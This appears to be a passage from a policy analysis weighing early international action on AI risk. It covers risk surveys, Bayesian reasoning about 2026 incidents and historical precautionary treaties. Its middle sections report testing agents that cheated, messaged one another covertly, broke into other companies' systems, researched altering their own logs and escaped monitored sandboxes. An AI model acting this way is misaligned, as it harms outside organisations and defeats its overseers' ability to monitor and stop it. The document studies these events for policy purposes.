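| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Middle 90% of answers: 0% to 70% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% | 95% interval for the median: 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | Median 3% | 95% interval for the median: 0.49% to 10% |
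| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Not comparable |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% | 95% interval for the mean: 16.9% to 26.4% |

The ranges in the last column measure different things. The range of 0 to 70 per cent in the first row, from Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, shows how much individual researchers disagreed. The range for the Delphi study shows only how precisely it measured the experts' average. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

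The Delphi figure of 21.5 per cent is the highest in the table mainly because it uses the lowest threshold for catastrophe, a loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. Using it in the formula with the loss from extinction would be a serious mistake. Adding up the figures for separate risks would be another, because the same disaster could be counted more than once.

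Survey estimates of these risks depend on how the question is asked. The median was 5 per cent when Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, but 10 per cent when they asked another group only about cases caused by humans' inability to control AI. The first question includes those cases, so its probability cannot be lower. In a separate 2023 survey, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered with a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered with a "1 in X" chance.

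Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey fell between 40 and 60 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference from the survey partly to the audience having chosen to attend. Saeri and colleagues warn that their own volunteers may also be more worried than other experts.

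Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. This agreement adds little evidence because the models probably learned from many of the same texts, including published surveys. Kauk does not treat their answers as independent judgements.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody can directly check forecasters' accuracy on human-level AI, but their shorter-term forecasts provide some evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants in the 2022 tournament, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. This is a reason to give the 0.38 per cent less weight, though people who misjudge test scores are not necessarily wrong about extinction. Superforecasters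 also no longer expect slower progress than experts on every measure. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

A survey reported in November 2026 asked about policy more directly. More than half of the AI researchers in it favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, 35 per cent of researchers told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ too much for the results to establish a trend. A researcher's answer about policy also depends on their views on *p*, *L*, *C* and *e*, and expertise in AI helps much more in judging some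 of these than others.

### Which disagreements would change the decision

Many disagreements about *p* don't affect a particular decision. In the example with *e* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.5, the threshold is 9.5 per cent. If two people disagree about the risk, one putting it at 10 per cent and the other at 50, both should act now. If their estimates are 0.1 and 5 per cent, both should wait.

Whether the 2023 survey supports early action depends on how a government summarises it, because the median of 5 per cent is below the threshold and the mean of 16.2 per cent is above it. If every researcher is equally likely to be right, the mean is the better guide, because it takes account of how high the highest answers are. But it also gives a lot of influence to a minority with extreme views, some of whom may have answered carelessly. The decision also depends on how fast AI is expected to progress. The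 expert panel's estimate is 2 per cent if progress is slow, which is well below the threshold, and 10 per cent if it is rapid, which is just above it.

The widest gap between estimates of the risk will probably not close soon. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. One of the best candidates was evidence that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but both groups together expected it to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

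With *L* = 100, *e* = 0.2 and no chance of a warning, the concerned group should be willing to pay up to 4 for the measure and the sceptics only 0.024. The two groups could still agree on a cheaper measure. If a reporting system cost 0.001 and removed 1 per cent of the risk, its threshold would be 0.1 per cent, and even the sceptics should support it.

Disagreement about *e* can matter as much as disagreement about *p*. The Delphi experts also estimated each risk assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. Under that assumption, the chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5 to about 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities, and from about 17 to 9 per cent for AI misalignment. Taken at face value, these changes suggest an *e* of a little under 0.5, which would lower the threshold at *w* = 0.5 to about 4 per cent. Someone who put *p* at 5 per cent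 would then have reason to act now. But Saeri and colleagues did not define the efforts, so each expert could imagine different measures, and none was judging a particular treaty.

Even with an *e* that high, a probability of 21.5 per cent does not justify every measure against the smaller catastrophes that the Delphi study counted. If the loss were exactly $100 billion, a measure that cost $10 billion and removed 44 per cent of the risk would need a probability of about 23 per cent to break even.

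The formula also requires the probability of catastrophe if states do not act, and most surveys do not collect estimates of it. The Delphi study does, in its "business as usual" scenario. But some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so their estimates already account for a warning and a response. Combining those estimates with a high *w* would count the warning twice and make waiting look safer than it is.

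The panel did expect smaller disasters. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one in four chance of coming by 2031. The forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. These forecasts are not estimates of *w*, because a power cut that killed 50 people might lead to better rules for power grids without persuading any government that it could lose control of AI.

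## Whether the incidents of 2026 count as evidence of the larger danger

The case for waiting assumes that states would recognise a clear warning. They may have received one between July and September 2026, when four AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. People disagree about whether the break-ins show anything worse than poor security.

### The breach of Hugging Face

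OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own, had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI left out the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents behind the breach ran on a research model that the company had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release.

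Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some seem to have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that in May agents in training had started leaving one another messages on its internal systems, although it had meant to keep them apart. In July agents under evaluation did the same, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

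*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers at the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. They mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Most had already got the right answer by cheating but wrongly expected the scorer to reject it, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while others refused.

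According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and access keys, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The incident fits the third of the four grades of evidence, a real incident without severe harm.

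OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner. An internal team noticed the messages in late May. On 27 June staff investigated a security alert, traced it to the test and advised that the run did not need to stop. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and disclosed it on the 16th, without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder, when OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then shut down the tests, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model.

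In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company has since put the burden of proof on staff who want to continue. After a very serious alert, they are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Much of this account comes from OpenAI itself. The METR and Redwood researchers saw more than a thousand transcripts, but they spent only six days at the company, relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse the data, and did not examine the earlier events in training. METR also acknowledges that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

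### Break-ins by Anthropic, Google and Meta models

Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and eventually found four incidents. In each, a Claude model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some records.

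On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the targets were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them carry on, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic does not consider this behaviour a new kind of misalignment, and it found no attempt to hide evidence.

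Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords to enter one company's systems and used credentials it had found to enter the other two, and that it stopped once it had identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes the incidents to human error and says Gemini reportedly took no information.

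Meta blamed Irregular, an outside testing firm, for a misconfiguration that gave Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, according to Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Irregular had also run the Google test. The firm said that Meta's case involved the same fault as Anthropic's and was not a "sandbox escape", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

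*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes another incident, in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI, a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain this case.

### The UN panel's three conditions

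The UN's scientific panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September. Bengio said researchers had been warning for years that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was able to pursue that goal and worked in an environment that let it do so. All three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to the UN press release.

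Each condition is a matter of degree, however. The agents' goal was to pass a test, not to gain power for its own sake. They could break into well-defended servers, but OpenAI shut them down once it understood what they were doing. The environment was unusually permissive because the normal safeguards were off. A severe loss of control would probably require agents with broader goals and the ability to keep operating while people tried to stop them.

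The panel finds that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. It is more worried that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. In that case, stronger barriers might not be enough, because future agents could understand them and plan around them.

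*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. But the panel does not take that uncertainty, or OpenAI's success in stopping the agents, as reassurance about more capable ones. A government therefore cannot cite the brief as proof of danger or as reassurance.

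### An ordinary security lapse or a general problem

Some security experts see little new in the break-ins. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written by McKerchar for the security company Sophos, argues that the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about a new kind of attacker, and that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. Truesec, another security company, questions talk of "dangerous rogue AI agents" because OpenAI apparently let its agent run for several days without human supervision. OpenAI's later tests support this view. The models' tendency to attack other systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for customers. OpenAI's current monitoring would also have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

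Other findings suggest a more general problem. OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the behaviour by giving agents credit for answers they got by cheating. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed off-limits infrastructure increasingly often. OpenAI says all current frontier models cheat in this way to some extent, and developers want persistent agents because they are useful. OpenAI nevertheless calls the breach an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents to coincide, and in its blog post the same day it also called it a "warning shot".

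Both explanations can be partly right. The error in Anthropic's test explains how Mythos 5 reached real companies, but not why it kept attacking despite signs that the companies were real. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta from OpenAI's case, in which an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online.

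The explanations lead to different predictions. If the break-ins were only a security lapse, they should hardly ever occur in ordinary use, and they should become rare once developers isolate and monitor their tests properly, even as models improve. If they were early cases of a general problem, similar behaviour should keep appearing in new settings, including at companies that have fixed the known faults, and should become harder to contain as models grow more capable.

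The evidence since the summer is mixed. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors. AISI had turned off the safeguards designed to block such attacks. The results suggest that training can reduce the behaviour, but not that it will do so reliably at every company.

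### How far the breach should move belief

Suppose that before the breach someone saw a 10 per cent chance that current training methods generally produce agents that increasingly escape the limits humans set as models improve. Suppose also that a breach like this one was three times more likely if this problem was real than if it was not.

If 100 of 1,000 possible worlds have the problem, and a breach occurs in 60 per cent of those 100 and 20 per cent of the other 900, it occurs in 60 worlds with the problem and 180 without it. The breach has happened, so the actual world is one of these 240. The chance that it has the problem is 60 in 240, or 25 per cent.

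This is an example of *Bayes' rule*, which can be written more briefly using odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a 10 per cent chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of three multiplies those odds to 3 to 9, a chance of 25 per cent.

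The 25 per cent is the chance that there is a general problem, not the chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance with the problem and a 1 per cent chance without it, the breach raises the overall chance from 2.9 to about 5.8 per cent. In the earlier example of a measure that costs 1 and removes a fifth of the risk of losing 100, the threshold for acting now is 5 per cent if no later warning will come and 9.5 per cent if there is an even chance of one. The breach therefore justifies acting now only in the first case.

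Nobody has measured the factor of three, and people dispute it because they disagree about how likely the breach was without a general problem. A sceptic can argue that it was likely anyway, because OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and turned off the usual safeguards. If a general problem made a breach only 1.2 times as likely, the 10 per cent rises to about 12 per cent.

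Someone more worried can point out that the agents recognised in writing that the attack was out of bounds, and that they researched how to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. If behaviour like this is ten times as likely with a general problem, the 10 per cent probability of such a problem rises to about 53 per cent. But OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers in addition to the automated scorer, which is a reason to choose a factor lower than ten.

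People who agree on how much the incidents raise the odds of the larger danger can still disagree about how likely it is. If the incidents triple the odds, someone who started at 1 per cent should move to about 3 per cent, and someone who started at 50 per cent should move to 75 per cent. The two would need much more evidence to reach the same view.

The Anthropic, Google and Meta models got online through the same fault at the same testing firm, so the second and third cases add little evidence about how often containment fails. Multiplying the odds by three again for each company would therefore be a mistake. With four companies the factor would be 81, which would raise a probability of 10 per cent to 90. The models' behaviour once they were online is more informative. Gemini stopped after identifying its targets as real. An internal Anthropic model also stopped, but in most reruns from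 points in the same transcript it kept attacking.

It is also somewhat reassuring that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. However, the first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million for signs of internet access, so most of the transcripts provide little evidence of what a model would do if it could attack a real company.

### Why a clean test proves less than it seems to

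Before these disclosures, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had reported that models were becoming more likely to distinguish tests from real use. This makes passing a safety test less reassuring. For example, a model with the general problem might recognise the test and pass it nine times in ten, while a model without the problem would always pass. In that case, a pass should lower the chance that a model has the problem only from 25 to about 23 per cent.

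Developers also rely on monitoring, often by having one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported AISI's finding that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

A monitor learns less from a model's written reasoning if the model can do hard work without writing anything down. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes.

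AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused 64 per cent of the time, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Because the models were told to escape, the results do not show how often they would try on their own.

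Anthropic's experience shows how tests and monitors can fail. Its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as in the four incidents, partly because Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. One of its newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

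Alarming test results can mislead too. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have behaved better on the real internet. But Mythos 5 also wrote that its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking real systems.

### Observations that should change minds

The table lists observations that should raise or lower concern about a general problem, with the evidence up to early December 2026.

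| Observation | Effect on concern | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Successive models attack unauthorised targets less often | Lower | Mixed: Anthropic's newer models did, but AISI found the opposite for GPT-6 Astra |
| Agents stop safely when a task is impossible | Lower | OpenAI is training its models to do this |
| Monitors catch a growing share of escapes | Lower | The opposite in AISI's weakest sandbox |
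| Agents break out despite the safeguards used for customers | Raise | OpenAI's tests suggest this is much less likely |
| Agents try to deceive human investigators | Raise | OpenAI found little evidence of this |
| Agents resist shutdown | Raise | OpenAI reported no resistance when it ended the tests |

A long period without incidents should also lower concern, but only if somebody would have noticed any that occurred. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, and companies may keep quiet about what they find. The UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Sharing incident reports would therefore make a rise in incidents easier to detect, and would make a year with few reports more reassuring.

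Some of those who worry about loss of control have at least partly said in advance what would change their minds, which makes them more convincing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May, described ways oversight could deteriorate, and by December the institute had measured several of them. METR studied AI agents at four leading companies in February and March. According to URIBurner's summary of that study, *Frontier Risk Report*, METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them robust against serious efforts to shut them down. The July breach broadly fits that description.

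The UN panel's press release, however, does not say what would reduce the panel's concern. If people treat every incident as a warning and every quiet period as a sign of concealment, no evidence could disprove the danger.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. Nearly every break-in exploits some weakness that better security could have removed, so almost no incident could disprove the claim that security basics decide the outcome. A more testable version is that unauthorised attacks will become rare within a year at companies that isolate and monitor their agents properly, even as the agents become more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor have made testable predictions about AI as a normal technology, but they have not specified which failures should lead to which restrictions.

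The adversarial collaboration on AI risk came closer to a shared test by asking whether AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. OpenAI's agents acquired credentials and access to other companies' computers, but OpenAI did not report that they copied themselves elsewhere or avoided shutdown, so the breach met only part of that test. The Call for Control sets no comparable test for governments.

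## How earlier international decisions made ahead of proof turned out

States have several times restricted something before anyone had shown that it caused the harm they feared. It is fairer to judge these decisions by what people knew at the time than by how they turned out, because a precaution can be sensible even if it proves unnecessary, and reckless decisions sometimes end well.

### The ozone layer

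Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. In 1974 chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the ozone layer, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Industry had tested CFCs thoroughly and found them safe, but nobody had considered their effects 30 miles up.

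Governments signed the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985, agreeing to research, cooperation and monitoring but setting no limits on CFCs, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. That May, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. Talks on limits opened in December 1986, and in September 1987 states signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrialised countries would roughly halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

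Accounts differ on how strong the evidence was when the Montreal Protocol was negotiated. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the 1985 report attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. But Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that during the negotiations most scientists thought the hole was an anomaly that might have natural causes. Both accounts can be right, since the British team suspected chlorine but existing models had not predicted the hole. The evidence was weaker outside Antarctica. Thirty years of measurements showed no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least 20 years at existing levels of emissions.

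Benedick was the chief American negotiator, and his treaty looks bolder when he stresses the uncertainty. The negotiators did have a well-studied mechanism, because chemists could reproduce the reactions in a laboratory. American law also set a low standard of proof. Since 1977 the government could regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health.

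In March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, an international panel confirmed that ozone over heavily populated northern regions had declined since 1969 and that CFCs and related gases had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The damage was worse than the models had predicted. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen to more than three times its natural level with no visible effect before it crossed an unexpected threshold and the ozone began to collapse each spring. The decades without visible damage were therefore not evidence of safety. American and Japanese satellite systems had missed the loss because their operators had programmed the computers to reject readings so far below the expected range.

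The Montreal Protocol's 1987 limits were too weak for a problem this serious, but the treaty made them easy to tighten. Panels of independent experts regularly review the science and the available technology. If the parties cannot agree unanimously on faster cuts to a chemical already covered, a large majority can decide, and the decision binds every party. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals has grown from 8 to more than 90. Under MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence, by contrast, either the United States or China could block a permanent tightening of the limits.

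Industry was divided. European producers resisted, and Benedick's team once found an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer. In the United States, a coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, before the talks began. DuPont, a leading producer, still told Congress in 1987 that the science was inconclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. In March 1988, days after the panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

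Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on substitutes began long before the treaty and made agreement easier. Benedick gives the treaty more credit. Its targets were initially beyond the best technology available, but companies now knew that the CFC market would shrink, so research into replacements became profitable. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes. The treaty and the work on substitutes probably helped each other, and either way a company could give up CFCs and still sell refrigerators.

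### Weather weapons and blinding lasers

During the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds to prolong the monsoon and flood enemy supply routes. Newspapers revealed the programme in 1972, the Senate called for a treaty, and in 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The resulting convention, ENMOD, opened for signature in 1977 and bans hostile changes to the environment, such as artificial earthquakes or cyclones, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Vöneky (2020), in *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War*, describes the cloud seeding as the first confirmed case of "meteorological warfare". Weather modification had therefore already been used in war before the ban, but the large-scale techniques the ban mainly targeted were speculative.

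The superpowers gave up very little. Jarose's *A Sleeping Giant?* cites American government papers in which officials privately accepted that weather modification had limited military uses and that ending the research would be no great loss. The Pentagon also insisted on the threshold of widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, apparently so it could still make fog or rain for tactical purposes.

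Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026), in *ENMOD*, report that the convention has 78 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. No state has ever made a formal complaint under it, and the parties last held a review conference in 1992. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken argue that new technology has made the convention more relevant, but so far there is little reason to credit it with preventing weather warfare, since nobody seems to have been close to waging it.

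Blinding lasers are a better test, because manufacturers had them almost ready for sale. Doswald-Beck, who was a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recounts the history in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). When Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts on how lasers damage eyes and how sudden blindness affects people. In January 1995, at the last preparatory meeting, only the United States opposed a new protocol.

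That spring a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Ministries that had thought the danger remote took it seriously once they learned of these weapons. The Pentagon reversed its position on 1 September after pressure from campaigners and members of Congress. By the time states adopted the protocol on 13 October, it had also ordered the Army to cancel its laser.

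Doctors already knew that lasers could blind people, but it was uncertain whether armies would use them that way. With loss of control of AI, it is also uncertain whether the technology can do the harm at all. The protocol is also narrow. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind but not their production, because several states objected that a production ban would require verification. It also lets armies keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance, even if these sometimes blind people by accident.

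SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, considers the military value of blinding lasers limited. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the law professor Crootof (2015) writes that a weapons ban is more likely to succeed if, among other things, the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, armies do not yet rely on it, the ban has a clear scope, and other states can identify violations. The ban on blinding lasers met many of these conditions. Soldiers could use other weapons instead, including lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily and ordinary guns. No state has used a permanently blinding laser in war.

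Crootof was replying to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presents the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons. The paper emphasises the fear that the lasers would spread. The ICRC's experts expected rich countries to be the only ones with them for 20 or 30 years at most, and Human Rights Watch believes this helped convince militaries that they would be safer if nobody had the lasers. The argument should be stronger for AI, since freely downloadable models are only months behind the best.

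An older ban supports Crootof's emphasis on military value. In 1899 states meeting at The Hague renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Germany, France and Britain all accepted this rule but fired gas shells in the First World War, when they thought gas might help them win. Low military value therefore explains most of why ENMOD was adopted so easily, and a good part of why the ban on blinding lasers succeeded.

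### Asilomar and rules that loosened

The ozone rules became stricter as evidence came in, but the rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, became looser. When the technique was new, some biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to suspend certain experiments. The following February, about 140 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait.

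Nobody had shown that any of this work was dangerous. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and other governments wrote their own. Researchers then tested directly for the feared dangers, and in 1979 one team reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. American officials had begun to relax the rules by then, and in the early 1980s they exempted most experiments.

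The precautions hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiments to a high-security laboratory in England. But the delay was short, since insulin made in bacteria was on sale by 1982.

Asilomar shows that researchers can restrain themselves before any accident and that officials can lift precautions that are no longer needed. Restraining that research was easier than restraining AI developers would be, because governments funded most of it and could withhold grants. The feared harm was also specific enough to test on mice, whereas no similar experiment could show that a future AI system would remain under control.

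### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The experts unanimously advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

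The epidemic never came. Officials suspended the campaign in December, after about 40 million vaccinations, because the vaccine appeared to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. One in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed the syndrome, and some of them died. The rate among others was less than one in a million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would mean 200 to 400 cases instead of fewer than 40.

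Ford's decision to vaccinate the country against swine flu in 1976 was more defensible than its outcome suggests. He asked Congress for $135 million, and the mild pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a loss that size, the spending would have been justified as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 per cent. Lawsuits and other expenses raised the final cost to roughly $225 million, which would raise the threshold to about 12 per cent, not counting the vaccine injuries.

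The process was worse than the decision. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea, although a few members reportedly dismissed it during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long. Early studies in volunteers and monkeys suggested that the virus was mild. A stockpile, the kind of option Sunstein recommends buying, would have cost nearly as much to produce but would have harmed nobody in storage.

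### Genetically modified crops and nuclear power

By the spring of 1977 it was clear to everyone that swine flu had been a false alarm. Mistakes are harder to identify when the danger is still disputed, as it is with genetically modified crops. European governments held up approvals of these crops for years, which led to the Biotech case at the WTO. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from them were less safe than other foods. Hansen and Tickner list genetically modified organisms as a case on which "the jury is still out". Their chapter appeared in a report by the European Environment Agency, which was not neutral on the subject. Another passage of the report, quoted by the Nature Institute, urges precaution over these crops.

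Critics of precaution often cite Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A because a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills children. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that delays to the rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. Other researchers reply that the rice was not ready for farmers for much of that time because breeders had trouble getting good yields. The estimate depends on how much of the delay regulators and campaigners caused.

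The same problem affects estimates for nuclear power. Some critics argue that excessive fear after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 ended the construction of new American reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that orders had collapsed earlier, as borrowing became more expensive and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. By late 1975, utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors.

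That answer does not work for Germany, which closed 8 of its 17 reactors after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Stephen Jarvis and two other economists later estimated that the German phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by the fossil fuel plants that replaced the lost power. The estimate excludes any nuclear accident that the closures may have prevented. The victims of such a policy are as hard to identify as the people saved by a successful precaution.

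### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out whether precaution often leads to unnecessary regulation. They collected 88 alleged examples by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and by interviewing experts. Most of the cases came from a few writers who had complained about false alarms. To count as genuine, a case had to meet two criteria:

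- Regulators suspected a risk and took mandatory action to reduce it. Further research or a public warning did not count.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

Their table sorts the cases as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
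| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

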